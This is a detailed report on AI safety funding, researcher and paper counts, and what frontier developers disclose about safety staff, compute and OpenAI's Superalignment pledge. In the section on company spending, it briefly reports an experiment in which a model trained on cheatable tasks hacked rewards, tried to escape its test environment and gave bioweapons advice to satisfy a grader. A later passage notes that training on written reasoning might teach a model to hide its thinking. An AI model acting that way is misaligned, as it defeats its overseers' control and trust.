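| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target on a hiring page since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | "Up to" this sum, for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 | Target in a job advertisement |
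| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Recommendations from a finished round |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Expected size of a round with no published results |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Projection from grants made by November |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | 10 | Share of a gift spread over three to seven years |
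| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Projection from grants made by November |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Estimate for the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | |

Published records cover much less than the 2026 total of $1.85 billion. By autumn, Coefficient's two public lists showed about $287 million in grants for the year. Adding SFF's round, BlueDot's grants and Manifund's own grants brings the sum to about $367 million, or a fifth of the total. Coefficient has also announced, but not listed, three large grants to Resolution, Redwood and a planned mathematicians' institute, which would raise the sum to about $607 million. Much of the rest may well arrive, but outsiders can't yet trace it to a recipient.

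Coefficient's $1 billion is the most important entry. Manifund took the figure from a post by Luke Muehlhauser, who works at Coefficient, and describes it as money for catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving stated in September 2026 that it was "on track to commit over $1 billion" that year to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training and recruiting people for the field), with biosecurity counted separately. The forecast is believable because Coefficient had committed $352 million in August alone, more than its public lists showed for the whole year. But such forecasts can change quickly. In March, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) had warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time helping to start new organisations.

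The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is far less certain. Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, reported that the foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, had promised to award $1 billion within a year. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* describes the money as an early part of a $25 billion commitment. Neither amount is for safety alone, since the foundation also funds medical research, work on jobs and community programmes. Its "AI resilience" programme is the closest to safety, but it also covers preparation for natural disease outbreaks, alongside independent testing of AI models.

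In June the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, but it had not published a list of them by November. Manifund cites a report by Inside Philanthropy, a trade publication, that the foundation had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programmes by late September. Manifund's estimate for AI safety alone is higher than that total. The foundation counts approved grant agreements towards its promised $1 billion, so it could meet the promise while paying out much less.

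Longview Philanthropy mainly advises rich donors. Much of the money it directs never passes through its own accounts and could also appear in a list of the donors' grants. Manifund's figure for 2025 is $60 million, taken from a post by a Longview employee. Longview later gave a figure of $75 million for all its causes, and Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* puts the 2025 total at over $50 million, including nuclear projects. The only fund with a detailed public figure is small. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* reports raising $20 million and paying out $11.1 million to 18 organisations in its first nine months. The digest's estimate for Longview in 2026 has already fallen to $200 million, from $350 million in an earlier edition.

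SFF's entry is the best documented of the large ones. In its 2026 main round, SFF recommended $63.1 million across 115 grants, more than twice the top of its estimate. The total had fallen by about $1.4 million in the weeks after the announcement, and SFF warned that details might change again. The 2025 entry slightly overstates AI safety funding, because only about $29 million of that year's recommendations went to AI work. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google head Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave $10 million to 27 safety projects in 2025. It ran three more calls for proposals in 2026 but had announced no winners from them by November.

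Among the smaller funders, Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit that also covers animal welfare. Manifund expects $40 million from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, but the estimate in its own grants database is $25 million.

The table also omits some funds and pledges. The chipmaker Nvidia has promised researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five years. The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropies set up in 2023, had a little over $10 million and chose one group of projects from more than 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund now seems to be winding down. The Navigation Fund, another foundation, promised $20 million a year but apparently never provided it.

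### Growth or a wider definition?

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, roughly doubled its AI safety giving in a year by its own figures, which show commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for the same set of activities. McAleese puts its 2024 giving at $63.6 million and Manifund puts its 2025 giving at $409 million, which together would suggest a more than sixfold rise.

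The difference between McAleese's figure and Manifund's is about $346 million, which breaks down as follows:

- $104 million separates McAleese's count for 2024 from Coefficient's own count for that year.
- $183 million is growth between 2024 and 2025 on Coefficient's definition.
- $58 million separates Coefficient's own count for 2025 from Manifund's.

Growth in giving accounts for a little over half of the increase in dollars. It accounts for less of the proportional increase, because giving grew by a factor of 2.1 and the change in definition and coverage multiplied the result by another 3.1.

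Several things probably made McAleese's count so much lower. He used a narrow definition, while Manifund included the whole of the catastrophic risks fund. He may also have missed training programmes that Open Philanthropy had filed elsewhere. He updated his figures in January 2025, when the database probably lacked some grants from late 2024. Nobody has published a grant-by-grant comparison that would show how much each of these contributed.

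Growth may have been faster under a definition closer to McAleese's. Coefficient Giving reports that its technical AI safety team, which funds research, gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, 3.4 times as much. If McAleese's category grew at that rate, his method would have produced about $217 million for 2025, and the wider definition would account for slightly less than a doubling of the total. A fair estimate of the real growth is therefore a factor of 2 to 3.5.

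The same caution applies to the field as a whole. McAleese's and Manifund's totals suggest a fivefold increase from 2024 to 2025. But the combined total for three large funders with figures for both years on roughly the same basis a little less than doubled, from at most $239 million to about $446 million. Coefficient rose from $168 million to $351 million, SFF fell from $41 million to $35 million, and Longview rose from less than $30 million to $60 million.

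Growth in 2026 looks faster, and most of it isn't due to a change in definition. If Coefficient commits the $1 billion, its giving will have nearly tripled in a year and grown sixfold in two. Recipients will spend that money more slowly because many of the new grants last several years.

The letter from Coefficient's CEO credits the growth in 2025 partly to more capable AI, which made safety experiments more practical, and to a detailed call for research proposals. The September statement adds that transformative AI may come sooner than the staff had expected, and that new organisations need time to grow before other donors arrive. Coefficient did not present the increase as a response to the open letters.

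### Dependence on one funder

Coefficient supplied 72% of Manifund's total for 2025. Its share would fall to 54% in 2026 if every forecast came true, but the other funders' forecasts are mostly weaker than Coefficient's. The fall also overstates how far the sources of money have spread. Most of Coefficient's budget comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2026 Moskovitz also funded $29 million of SFF's main round and joined Lightcone Commons, a new scheme for pooling donors' grants, which SFF's original donor, Jaan Tallinn, is also backing. However, Coefficient raised over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, across all its causes.

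A field that depends on one donor can lose its money quickly, as FTX's grantees learned. The Long-Term Future Fund suffered a milder loss in 2023, when Open Philanthropy moved from funding it directly to matching other donors' gifts. The fund soon reported a shortfall of about $450,000 a month. It had been giving $5 million to $6 million a year, but recorded only $1.2 million in grants in 2025 and closed in August 2026. Its departing managers partly blamed institutional friction over certain kinds of grant, so the loss of Open Philanthropy's support doesn't fully explain the closure.

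A dominant funder's mistakes also affect more of the field. If its staff underrate a line of research, the people who work on it have few other places to apply. Researchers may hesitate to criticise the organisation that pays most of their colleagues. Coefficient describes staff time as the main limit on its work. Most of its grants now need active approval from only one person besides the main investigator, so a small number of people decide which projects much of the field pursues.

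There is a good case for tolerating concentrated funding. Coefficient began funding AI safety in 2015, when few other philanthropists would, and in 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, now a large training programme for safety researchers. A big funder can also act quickly. Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's planned institute 12 days after the first conversation. Splitting decisions among more people can also cause problems. SFF used twelve recommenders in 2026, and the head of the company that runs the process admitted that this caused confusion, delays and the loss of some grants that evaluators had recommended.

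The danger seems greatest for organisations with only one source of income, and having several funders is one way to reduce it. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters of FAR.AI, a Californian research group, and presents the variety as protection for the group's independence and against changes in funding. But it doesn't give each supporter's share, and Coefficient is among the five. If Coefficient supplied most of the money, losing it would still put the group in serious trouble.

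### Money from AI company shares

Much of the new money may come from people and institutions with stakes in AI companies. EA Funds, which runs the new Transformative AI Fund, cites an estimate by the writer Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give, across all causes. Longterm Wiki's *Longview Philanthropy* mentions pledges by Anthropic's founders to give away 80% of their wealth, and a modelled estimate of $27 billion to $76 billion in future donations linked to the company. The wiki rates its own analysis at 65 out of 100, and its figures depend on a share price that could fall and on donors keeping their pledges.

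The OpenAI Foundation is the clearest example of a conflict of interest. It owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its wealth grows when the company does well, yet it plans to fund industry standards and independent testing of AI models. A group that takes its money might soften a report on OpenAI's products or avoid studying them. The conflict is greater for policy grants, because a law that slows the industry could reduce the value of the foundation's shares. Until the foundation publishes its resilience grants, outsiders can't see whether it funds anyone who opposes OpenAI's interests.

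The source of a donation matters less when others can check the work. If a university team discovers a better way to detect deception in AI models, researchers elsewhere can repeat the experiment whoever paid for it. Refusing the money would probably lead shareholders to spend it on something else. A donor whose wealth is in AI shares also has the most to give when the industry is growing fastest, which may be when safety work is most urgent. But if a serious accident caused the shares to crash, the money would shrink just as demand for safety work rose.

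Some funders have adopted rules to limit conflicts of interest. Astralis, which pools gifts from more than a dozen donors, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. In October 2026, according to Manifund, Coefficient announced that it and Good Ventures would by default donate their shares in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in to the Against Malaria Foundation. The aim is to prevent Coefficient from profiting from the policies it funds. The rule covers only the two organizations' own investments, so Coefficient can still accept gifts from other donors who became rich through AI.

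## Counts of safety researchers and of safety papers

A grant produces research only if someone is available to do the work, so counts of safety researchers and papers are a useful check on the funding totals. The number of people in the field has grown more slowly than funding, and some funders now argue that a shortage of skilled people limits AI safety more than a shortage of money does.

### McAleese's headcount

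McAleese, who also compiled the funding overview, published the most detailed public headcount, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, in September 2025. He estimated that about 600 people worked on technical AI safety, meaning research on AI systems themselves, and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. These are full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. His estimates for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

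McAleese looked for organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that browses the web and compiles reports. He then visited their websites and estimated how many people worked at each. Where only some staff worked on AI safety, as is often the case at policy institutes, he guessed the fraction. This gave him 604 full-time equivalents at 67 active technical organisations and 500 at 49 non-technical ones.

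He also fitted an exponential curve to the technical staff numbers from 2010 to 2025, which gave growth of 21% a year. The rise from 300 to 600 in three years is faster, about 26% a year, because the field grew slowly until around 2020. The fitted rate is less reliable than the 2025 total because McAleese's table has only one staff figure for each organisation, alongside its founding year, so the earlier points must depend on an assumption about how each team grew.

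The fivefold rise in non-technical staff is probably due in part to a broader count. In the 2025 table, organisations that McAleese dates to 2022 or earlier have about 294 non-technical staff, nearly three times his 2022 estimate for all non-technical work. Those organisations may have hired quickly, but he may also have included groups he had previously left out. Some of the growth is certainly real. The European AI Office and AISI, which did not exist in 2022, together account for 75 people, and the number of researchers who list "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 to over 300.

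### Whom the headcount misses

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, objected that McAleese left out people who work on safety without using the label. He expected such omissions to outweigh any overcounting. He also thought the count of 10 technical staff at the centre was far too low, and would have said about 18. McAleese agreed that his total was only a proxy for the size of the field.

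The same critic noted that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that openly describe their work as AI safety. The technical table lists one group at a Chinese university, with 10 people.

The company figures are rough too. McAleese estimated that Anthropic had 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. If those teams were twice as large, the technical total would rise by 85, or 14%. His non-technical table lists 10 people each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but has no entry for Anthropic, which also employs policy staff.

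McAleese listed 75 people at AISI, one of the larger entries, and counted 50 of them as technical. The institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reported that AISI had "grown to over a 100 technical staff" by the end of the 2025–2026 financial year, more than twice McAleese's figure (DSIT, 2026). The dates differ by about six months, so hiring may explain some of the gap, and the department may define "technical" more loosely. Still, small university groups are presumably harder to count than AISI, which is a public body with a well-known website.

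The estimate also contains some overcounts, though they are smaller. McAleese accepted that he might have overestimated the number of researchers at some broad policy institutes, such as the Leverhulme Centre, and offered to lower the Centre's entry. His total of 1,100 is still more likely to be too low than too high, especially for universities and companies.

Nobody seems to have repeated the count in 2026. That May, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum extended McAleese's growth trend to get about 1,400 FTEs. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that this was probably an underestimate, because the 2025 figures left out company staff and relevant academics, but had no better number.

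### How many papers are about safety

Searching papers can identify researchers whom a list of organisations misses. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research project at Georgetown University, uses software to search a large database of academic articles for work on AI safety, regardless of who employs the researchers.

To train software to recognize safety research, ETO had staff at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology read a sample of articles and mark each one as safety research or not. The team then wrote simple rules, many of them based on keywords, and kept those with a precision of at least 74%, meaning that at least 74 of every 100 articles a rule picked out were about safety. The team used these rules to label a larger set of articles, trained a classifier on those labels, and ran it on every English-language AI article in the database.

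ETO's definition is deliberately broad, covering research to ensure that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in the real world. A paper on racial bias in credit scoring qualifies, as does one on helping a self-driving car cope with unusual road conditions. Most public policy research doesn't qualify, even if it discusses AI safety. The definition is therefore broader than McAleese's on technical research but narrower on policy, since nearly half of the people he counts work on policy, governance or advocacy.

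ETO's first release, *The state of global AI safety research*, found about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022. The second, *Still a drop in the bucket*, found about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023. Annual output of safety articles grew by 312% over that later period, but AI research as a whole also grew, and safety still made up only about 2% of it.

The newest data cover 2019 to 2024. According to ETO's *AI safety* page, American organisations produced 11,829 safety articles, 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. ETO's data on all AI research include 261,681 American articles, 14% of the total, which implies about 1.87 million worldwide. Safety articles therefore make up about 3% of all AI articles.

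Some of the rise from 2% to 3% may come from changes in the database. The earlier release counted 45,000 safety articles, or 2% of the total, which implies about 2.25 million AI articles. That is more than in the newer data, even though the field was growing. ETO may have rounded the earlier share down, or it may now classify fewer articles as AI research. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate records of where researchers work and an expanded classification of research fields. Growth rates within the new data are better evidence of a rising share. American safety articles grew by 66% from 2019 to 2024, while all American AI articles grew by 35%. In China the figures were 365% and 119%.

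Despite that growth, safety was about 1.5% of Chinese AI research over the six years, compared with about 4.5% in the United States. Chinese organisations contributed to 12% of the world's safety articles, even though ETO leaves out papers published only in Chinese. McAleese's single Chinese university group makes up less than 2% of the technical staff he counted, so his critic was probably right that China was underrepresented. But much of the Chinese work in ETO's data may concern ordinary reliability and bias, which McAleese did not set out to count.

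ETO's broad safety label strongly affects the company figures. Safety articles make up about 9% of IBM's AI publications and 7% of Microsoft's. IBM sells AI to banks and other businesses that need to explain automated decisions and avoid illegal discrimination, so its high share is unsurprising. The share is weak evidence of how much IBM does to prevent a catastrophe.

### Conference papers and company publications

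*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 study, used a narrower definition of safety and a smaller set of papers. It covered all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to mid-2026 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences. A language model assigned each paper to one of four categories based on its title and abstract. Fairness, truthfulness, reliability and explainability fell under categories other than safety, so the study excluded much of what ETO counts as safety.

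The safety category still contained 2,328 papers, or 4.2%. Its share rose from 0.3% in 2019 (nine papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers, counted before NeurIPS had taken place).

| Papers covered | Years | What counts as safety | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-language AI articles (ETO) | 2018–2023 | Broad, includes bias and explainability | About 2% |
| English-language AI articles (ETO) | 2019–2024 | Same | About 3%, calculated from country figures |
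| Three leading conferences | 2019 | Narrower, excludes fairness and general reliability | 0.3% |
| Three leading conferences | 2019–2026 | Same | 4.2% |
| ICLR and ICML only | 2026 | Same | 8.3% |

The narrower label gives a larger share for two reasons. The conference data run to 2026, after several years of rapid growth. ETO's total also includes much applied work, such as the roughly 10% of AI articles that concern medicine, while the three conferences mainly publish research on the underlying methods. Whether safety is "2%" or "8%" of AI research therefore depends on which research is counted.

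An even stricter definition would make the conference figure much smaller. The largest topic in the safety category, with 657 papers, is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Interpretability can help researchers detect a deceptive model, but it can also help them build a better product. Tests for dangerous capabilities, monitoring, deception, control and biological risk together account for only 154 papers, or 0.3% of everything the conferences accepted. That figure understates work on severe harm, because safety researchers publish much of their work as preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, which the study excludes.

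The conference data also support the criticism of McAleese's method. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had links to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available text did. The study's team estimates that it missed about 10% of affiliations, too few to change the result much. Most of the growth has come from researchers outside the organisations that McAleese counted. But we can't convert these papers into FTEs, because a professor who publishes one safety paper a year may spend the rest of the time on something else. As safety becomes a more popular topic, researchers may also describe work they were already doing as safety research.

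Company publications are harder to interpret. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety* (2026), a blogger collected 59 posts from OpenAI's research blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, then used an AI model to classify them by title as safety research or not. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic.

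The decline at Anthropic doesn't necessarily mean that the company cut its safety research. As the blogger points out, its product teams may have begun to publish more. The levels at the three companies aren't comparable, because a front-page blog post is very different from an entry in an index of papers. The 59 posts over ten years are also weak evidence of a trend at OpenAI.

### Money per person

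Manifund counted $566 million from private funders in 2025, or roughly $0.5 million for each of McAleese's 1,100 FTEs. If funding reaches the forecast $1.85 billion in 2026 and staff numbers grow by a quarter, to 1,375, funding per FTE will be about $1.3 million. Organisations would then have to raise salaries, buy much more computing power or leave some of the money unspent.

This ratio is crude, mainly because grants do not pay everyone in the headcount. About 245 of the 1,100 work for frontier developers or for AISI, CAISI and the European AI Office. Excluding them raises the 2025 figure to about $0.66 million. If McAleese also missed many grant-funded academics, the true figure is lower than that. Some of the money goes to training programmes, conferences and computing power rather than salaries, and many of the 2026 awards cover several years.

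The forecast may also be wrong. Outsiders could trace about $607 million of the 2026 total by autumn. Divided among 1,375 staff, that would be $0.44 million each, slightly less than in 2025. The ratio would be evidence of a serious shortage of people only if most of the promised money arrives.

### Are people now scarcer than money?

An AI safety project needs researchers to do the work, experienced staff to supervise them, and a grantmaker to approve the money. Adding people to one of these groups does little to increase the field's absorptive capacity if another group can't take on more work.

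The main shortage in technical research seems to be supervisors. In late 2025 the training programme MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described many talented junior people trying to enter the field and too few senior people to manage them. Even if there is money to hire more juniors, a senior researcher can mentor only a limited number before the quality of the work falls. Organisations therefore look for people who need almost no supervision and rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues.

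AI tools may be making this harder for beginners. Several interviewees said that senior engineers get much more out of AI coding assistants because they notice when the code is badly designed. Junior engineers often accept it, and someone has to rewrite it later. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

John Teichman, who conducted the interviews for MATS, called the report a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. A small sample of job advertisements fits his account. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) found 69 open positions at eight safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6% were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. Many senior positions are never advertised publicly, so their true share may be higher.

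The organisations may be causing part of the shortage themselves. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes interviews with 13 people who had worked for an average of 15 years in fields such as law, technology and consulting, and who called the move into AI safety the most complicated career change they had ever made. If employers depend on recommendations from people inside the field, an experienced manager from elsewhere will struggle to get one. A frustrated job-seeker on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that an organisation that turns away qualified applicants for lack of "fit" is not short of talent. That is too strong, since a good manager can still know too little about AI to direct research, but it does suggest that employers could ease the shortage by changing how they hire, without waiting for a new generation to gain experience.

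Muehlhauser (2026) argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that Coefficient Giving has more money than its staff can responsibly give away. A new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient hires one fewer, he wrote, that money will usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient had closed an open call for proposals so that its staff could spend more time designing new organisations and finding founders for them, which takes far longer than reviewing applications.

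The $30 million figure is plausible. Manifund estimates that about 30 of Coefficient's grant staff focus on AI safety. If they commit the planned $1 billion in 2026, they will average about $33 million each, up from roughly $14 million in 2025. That increase would show that a team can increase its spending much faster than its headcount, at least when it makes larger grants.

The blogger Scott Alexander was unconvinced. He named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. He pointed out that SFF takes on part-time recommenders who investigate for a month or two and then move millions of dollars. He argued that Coefficient could do the same if their judgement is good enough, and that SFF may be doing harm if it isn't. He could not see how SFF could be useful, Coefficient desperate for staff and good organisations still short of money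 all at once.

Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation might still have a funding gap. It may want to depend less on Coefficient, have received a grant recently, or be waiting for someone to review its request. In other cases, Coefficient thinks the extra money would do some good but less than its other options.

Only some of these reasons support his case. A queue of unreviewed requests does, because a shortage of grantmakers would produce one. But more staff would not necessarily change Coefficient's decisions to decline useful work because it expects better uses for the money later. Another commenter asked why Coefficient didn't investigate each grant less thoroughly instead. A Coefficient employee thought that funders had already started investigating grants less thoroughly over the past year.

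Commenters also disagreed about whether the field already has enough grantmakers. The one who estimated 1,400 FTEs compared them with about 50 full-time grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker. If a typical organisation has around ten people, each grantmaker would look after only about three organisations, which doesn't sound like too many. The Coefficient grantmaker replied that the number of people already in the field is the wrong comparison, because much of the job is to bring in people who would join if offered funding. That's a fair reply, but nobody knows how many such people there are, so the claim of a shortage becomes almost impossible to check.

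Most of the evidence for a shortage comes from people with a stake in the issue. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide, reports that other major funders have also complained of too few staff. It gives the example of two researchers who were leaving a large AI company and had other job offers. Coefficient gave them money to start an organisation, and a Coefficient staff member thinks they would probably have gone elsewhere if the decision had taken longer. But 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient is its main funder and that the guide's writer used to work there. Funders also set their own hiring standards, so unfilled posts may reflect their selectivity as much as a lack of capable people.

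Money can still be the main constraint for particular groups. An organisation that Coefficient considers below its funding bar, or has no time to assess, may be short of cash even while Coefficient has more money than it can use. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that the expected wave of donations will arrive slowly and unevenly, and that individual donors should support neglected projects before then. SFF's 2026 round was far larger than the fund had estimated, which is consistent with this.

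Funders can buy some of the missing capacity, but only with a delay. MATS plans to double its staff and fill more than 40 positions a year, according to its August 2026 advertisement for a *Recruiting Lead*. This should allow it to train more researchers, but in the meantime it will compete with research groups for experienced people, and new trainees will need time before they can supervise anyone. Hiring senior researchers away from universities and frontier developers is quicker, but some of the capacity one safety group gains this way comes from another.

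## What frontier developers disclose about safety staff, computing power and money

Company spending is the largest unknown in any estimate of what the world spends on AI safety. Philanthropies publish most of their grants and governments publish budgets, but frontier developers largely decide how much to reveal. Accounting rules don't require them to report safety as a separate expense, and if they did report it, each could define it differently.

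Safety spending is hard to separate from other spending, even with full access to a company's books, because the same work often makes a model both safer and easier to sell. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, McAleese credits OpenAI with inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that has people compare a model's answers and then trains the model towards the kind they prefer. This makes the model less likely to give dangerous advice, but it also makes the model follow instructions, which is what customers pay for. A company could therefore count all or none of the cost as safety spending.

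Work to stop models from cheating has the same double purpose. "Reward hacking" means scoring well on a training task without doing the task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed sets of tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model then tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Preventing reward hacking is therefore safety work, but Anthropic would have a commercial reason to do it even if nobody there worried about catastrophe, because a coding assistant that fakes its results is a poor product.

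### McAleese's estimate for 2023

McAleese put the safety spending of four companies at $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He estimated what each company's safety team would cost to run as a non-profit by guessing the team's size, multiplying it by a typical salary, and roughly doubling the result to cover taxes, insurance, offices and computing. He based the doubling on the tax returns of two non-profits, MIRI and Redwood Research, whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wages.

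| Company | Guessed size of safety team | Yearly cost per person | Estimated yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $400,000 | $1.6–15 million |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $600,000 | $2.9–20 million |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $600,000 | $6.2–32 million |
| Conjecture, a British start-up | 5–15 | $300,000 | $1.2–5.5 million |

McAleese's estimate leaves out Meta and xAI, and at least one of his guesses was probably too low. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that a single OpenAI safety team had about 25 members in May 2024, which is more than McAleese's maximum for the whole company. McAleese also estimated the cost of an Anthropic employee at $600,000, although doubling his salary figure of $360,000 gives $720,000.

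At the same cost per person, the 85 technical safety staff in McAleese's 2025 headcount for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would cost $45 million a year. This estimate covers payroll and a small allowance for everything else. McAleese thought that companies such as OpenAI spend far more on computing than the non-profits he used as a guide.

### What the companies published in 2026

Anthropic disclosed much more financial detail in October 2026, when it filed a prospectus for its share offering. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, or 55% of its revenue. That figure alone doesn't show how much went to safety research. A 1% share would be about $90 million in six months, almost three times McAleese's estimate for four companies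 over a full year, while a 10% share would be $895 million, more than Manifund's total for all private funders in 2025.

Staff numbers are nearly as hard to interpret. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by November 2026. In July the company was hiring 32 safety and security specialists to prevent misuse of its models, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026). Those posts equal about 0.6% of the November workforce, but vacancies don't show how many specialists Anthropic already employed. The posts also covered financial fraud, which a narrow count of safety funding would leave out.

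Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments names some of the teams involved. The Frontier Red Team and the Alignment Science team publish research on emerging dangers, and the Safeguards team tests models with outside experts. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals in security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Lists like these help outsiders see what a company considers safety work, but a team's name doesn't show how many people work on it.

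### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

The clearest test of a company's pledge began in July 2023, when OpenAI announced its Superalignment team. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team, which was set up to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. OpenAI said it had no solution and promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

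That wording was ambiguous. One person familiar with the team told Kahn that nobody ever explained how to calculate the amount. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth. The promise also applied only to computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI hypothetically had 100 units then and 1,000 two years later, the promised 20 units would have fallen from 20% of its computing power to 2%.

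According to six people familiar with the team, OpenAI did not give it anything close to 20%, however the promise is read. OpenAI reviewed computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra chips between reviews, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team still published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power blocked its more ambitious ideas.

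Five of the people Kahn interviewed said the trouble became worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members voted to fire Sam Altman and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost its only member with enough influence to argue for computing power. Another source said the problems had existed from the beginning.

Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned a few days later. OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, described this as folding the team into the company's broader research. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight others who left, including John Schulman, another co-founder.

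OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions about the 20%. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied publicly to Leike. They thanked him, wrote that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model", and argued for close testing of models under development over theoretical work on future ones. They defended a different research strategy but did not explain what happened to the computing power.

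The evidence that OpenAI fell short is good, although most of it comes from anonymous sources who feared for their jobs or shares. Those sources agreed on the main point, and Leike complained of a computing shortage under his own name. OpenAI had until July 2027 to deliver, so it could argue that it had not yet broken the promise in May 2024. That defence became much weaker once it disbanded the team that was supposed to receive the computing power.

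The pledge failed partly because it was impossible to check. OpenAI set no yearly amounts and published no record of how much computing power the team used. The managers who decided the team's share also had to supply the rest of the company. If OpenAI had promised a fixed number of chip-hours each quarter and let an outside auditor confirm them, the shortfall would have been visible within months.

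### Separate teams or shared responsibility

A developer can put safety research in a separate team with its own leaders and budget, or spread it among the groups that build and sell models. The best argument for a separate team is that its members can work on problems that won't affect the next product and can disagree with the people who want to release it. Superalignment shows the weakness of this arrangement. The team had a public mandate and a famous leader, but it depended on other managers for computing power and had little protection once its leader lost influence.

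Altman and Brockman's reply contains much of the case for spreading safety work across teams. They wanted a "very tight feedback loop" between testing and development, which is easier when the people who test a model work alongside those who train it. But staff who answer to a product manager may find it hard to delay the product. Safety staff are also almost impossible to count when engineers spend only part of the week on safety.

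Anthropic combines the two approaches. It has dedicated teams, but many goals in its roadmap require departments to work together. In early 2026, for example, the company was creating training tasks faster than its monitoring staff could vet them. It also discovered that some training runs had accidentally used the model's written reasoning as training material, which might teach a model to hide its thinking. The monitoring teams rebuilt the system, but the people who had created the tasks had to repair them. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use. It admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors, so some flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

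Who has the authority to stop a release matters more than how a company organises its safety staff. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that an internal Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI reviews the risks of new models, but the company's leaders can override it. It is unclear whether any internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a release without the agreement of top executives. The institute wants Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer and submit to independent audits.

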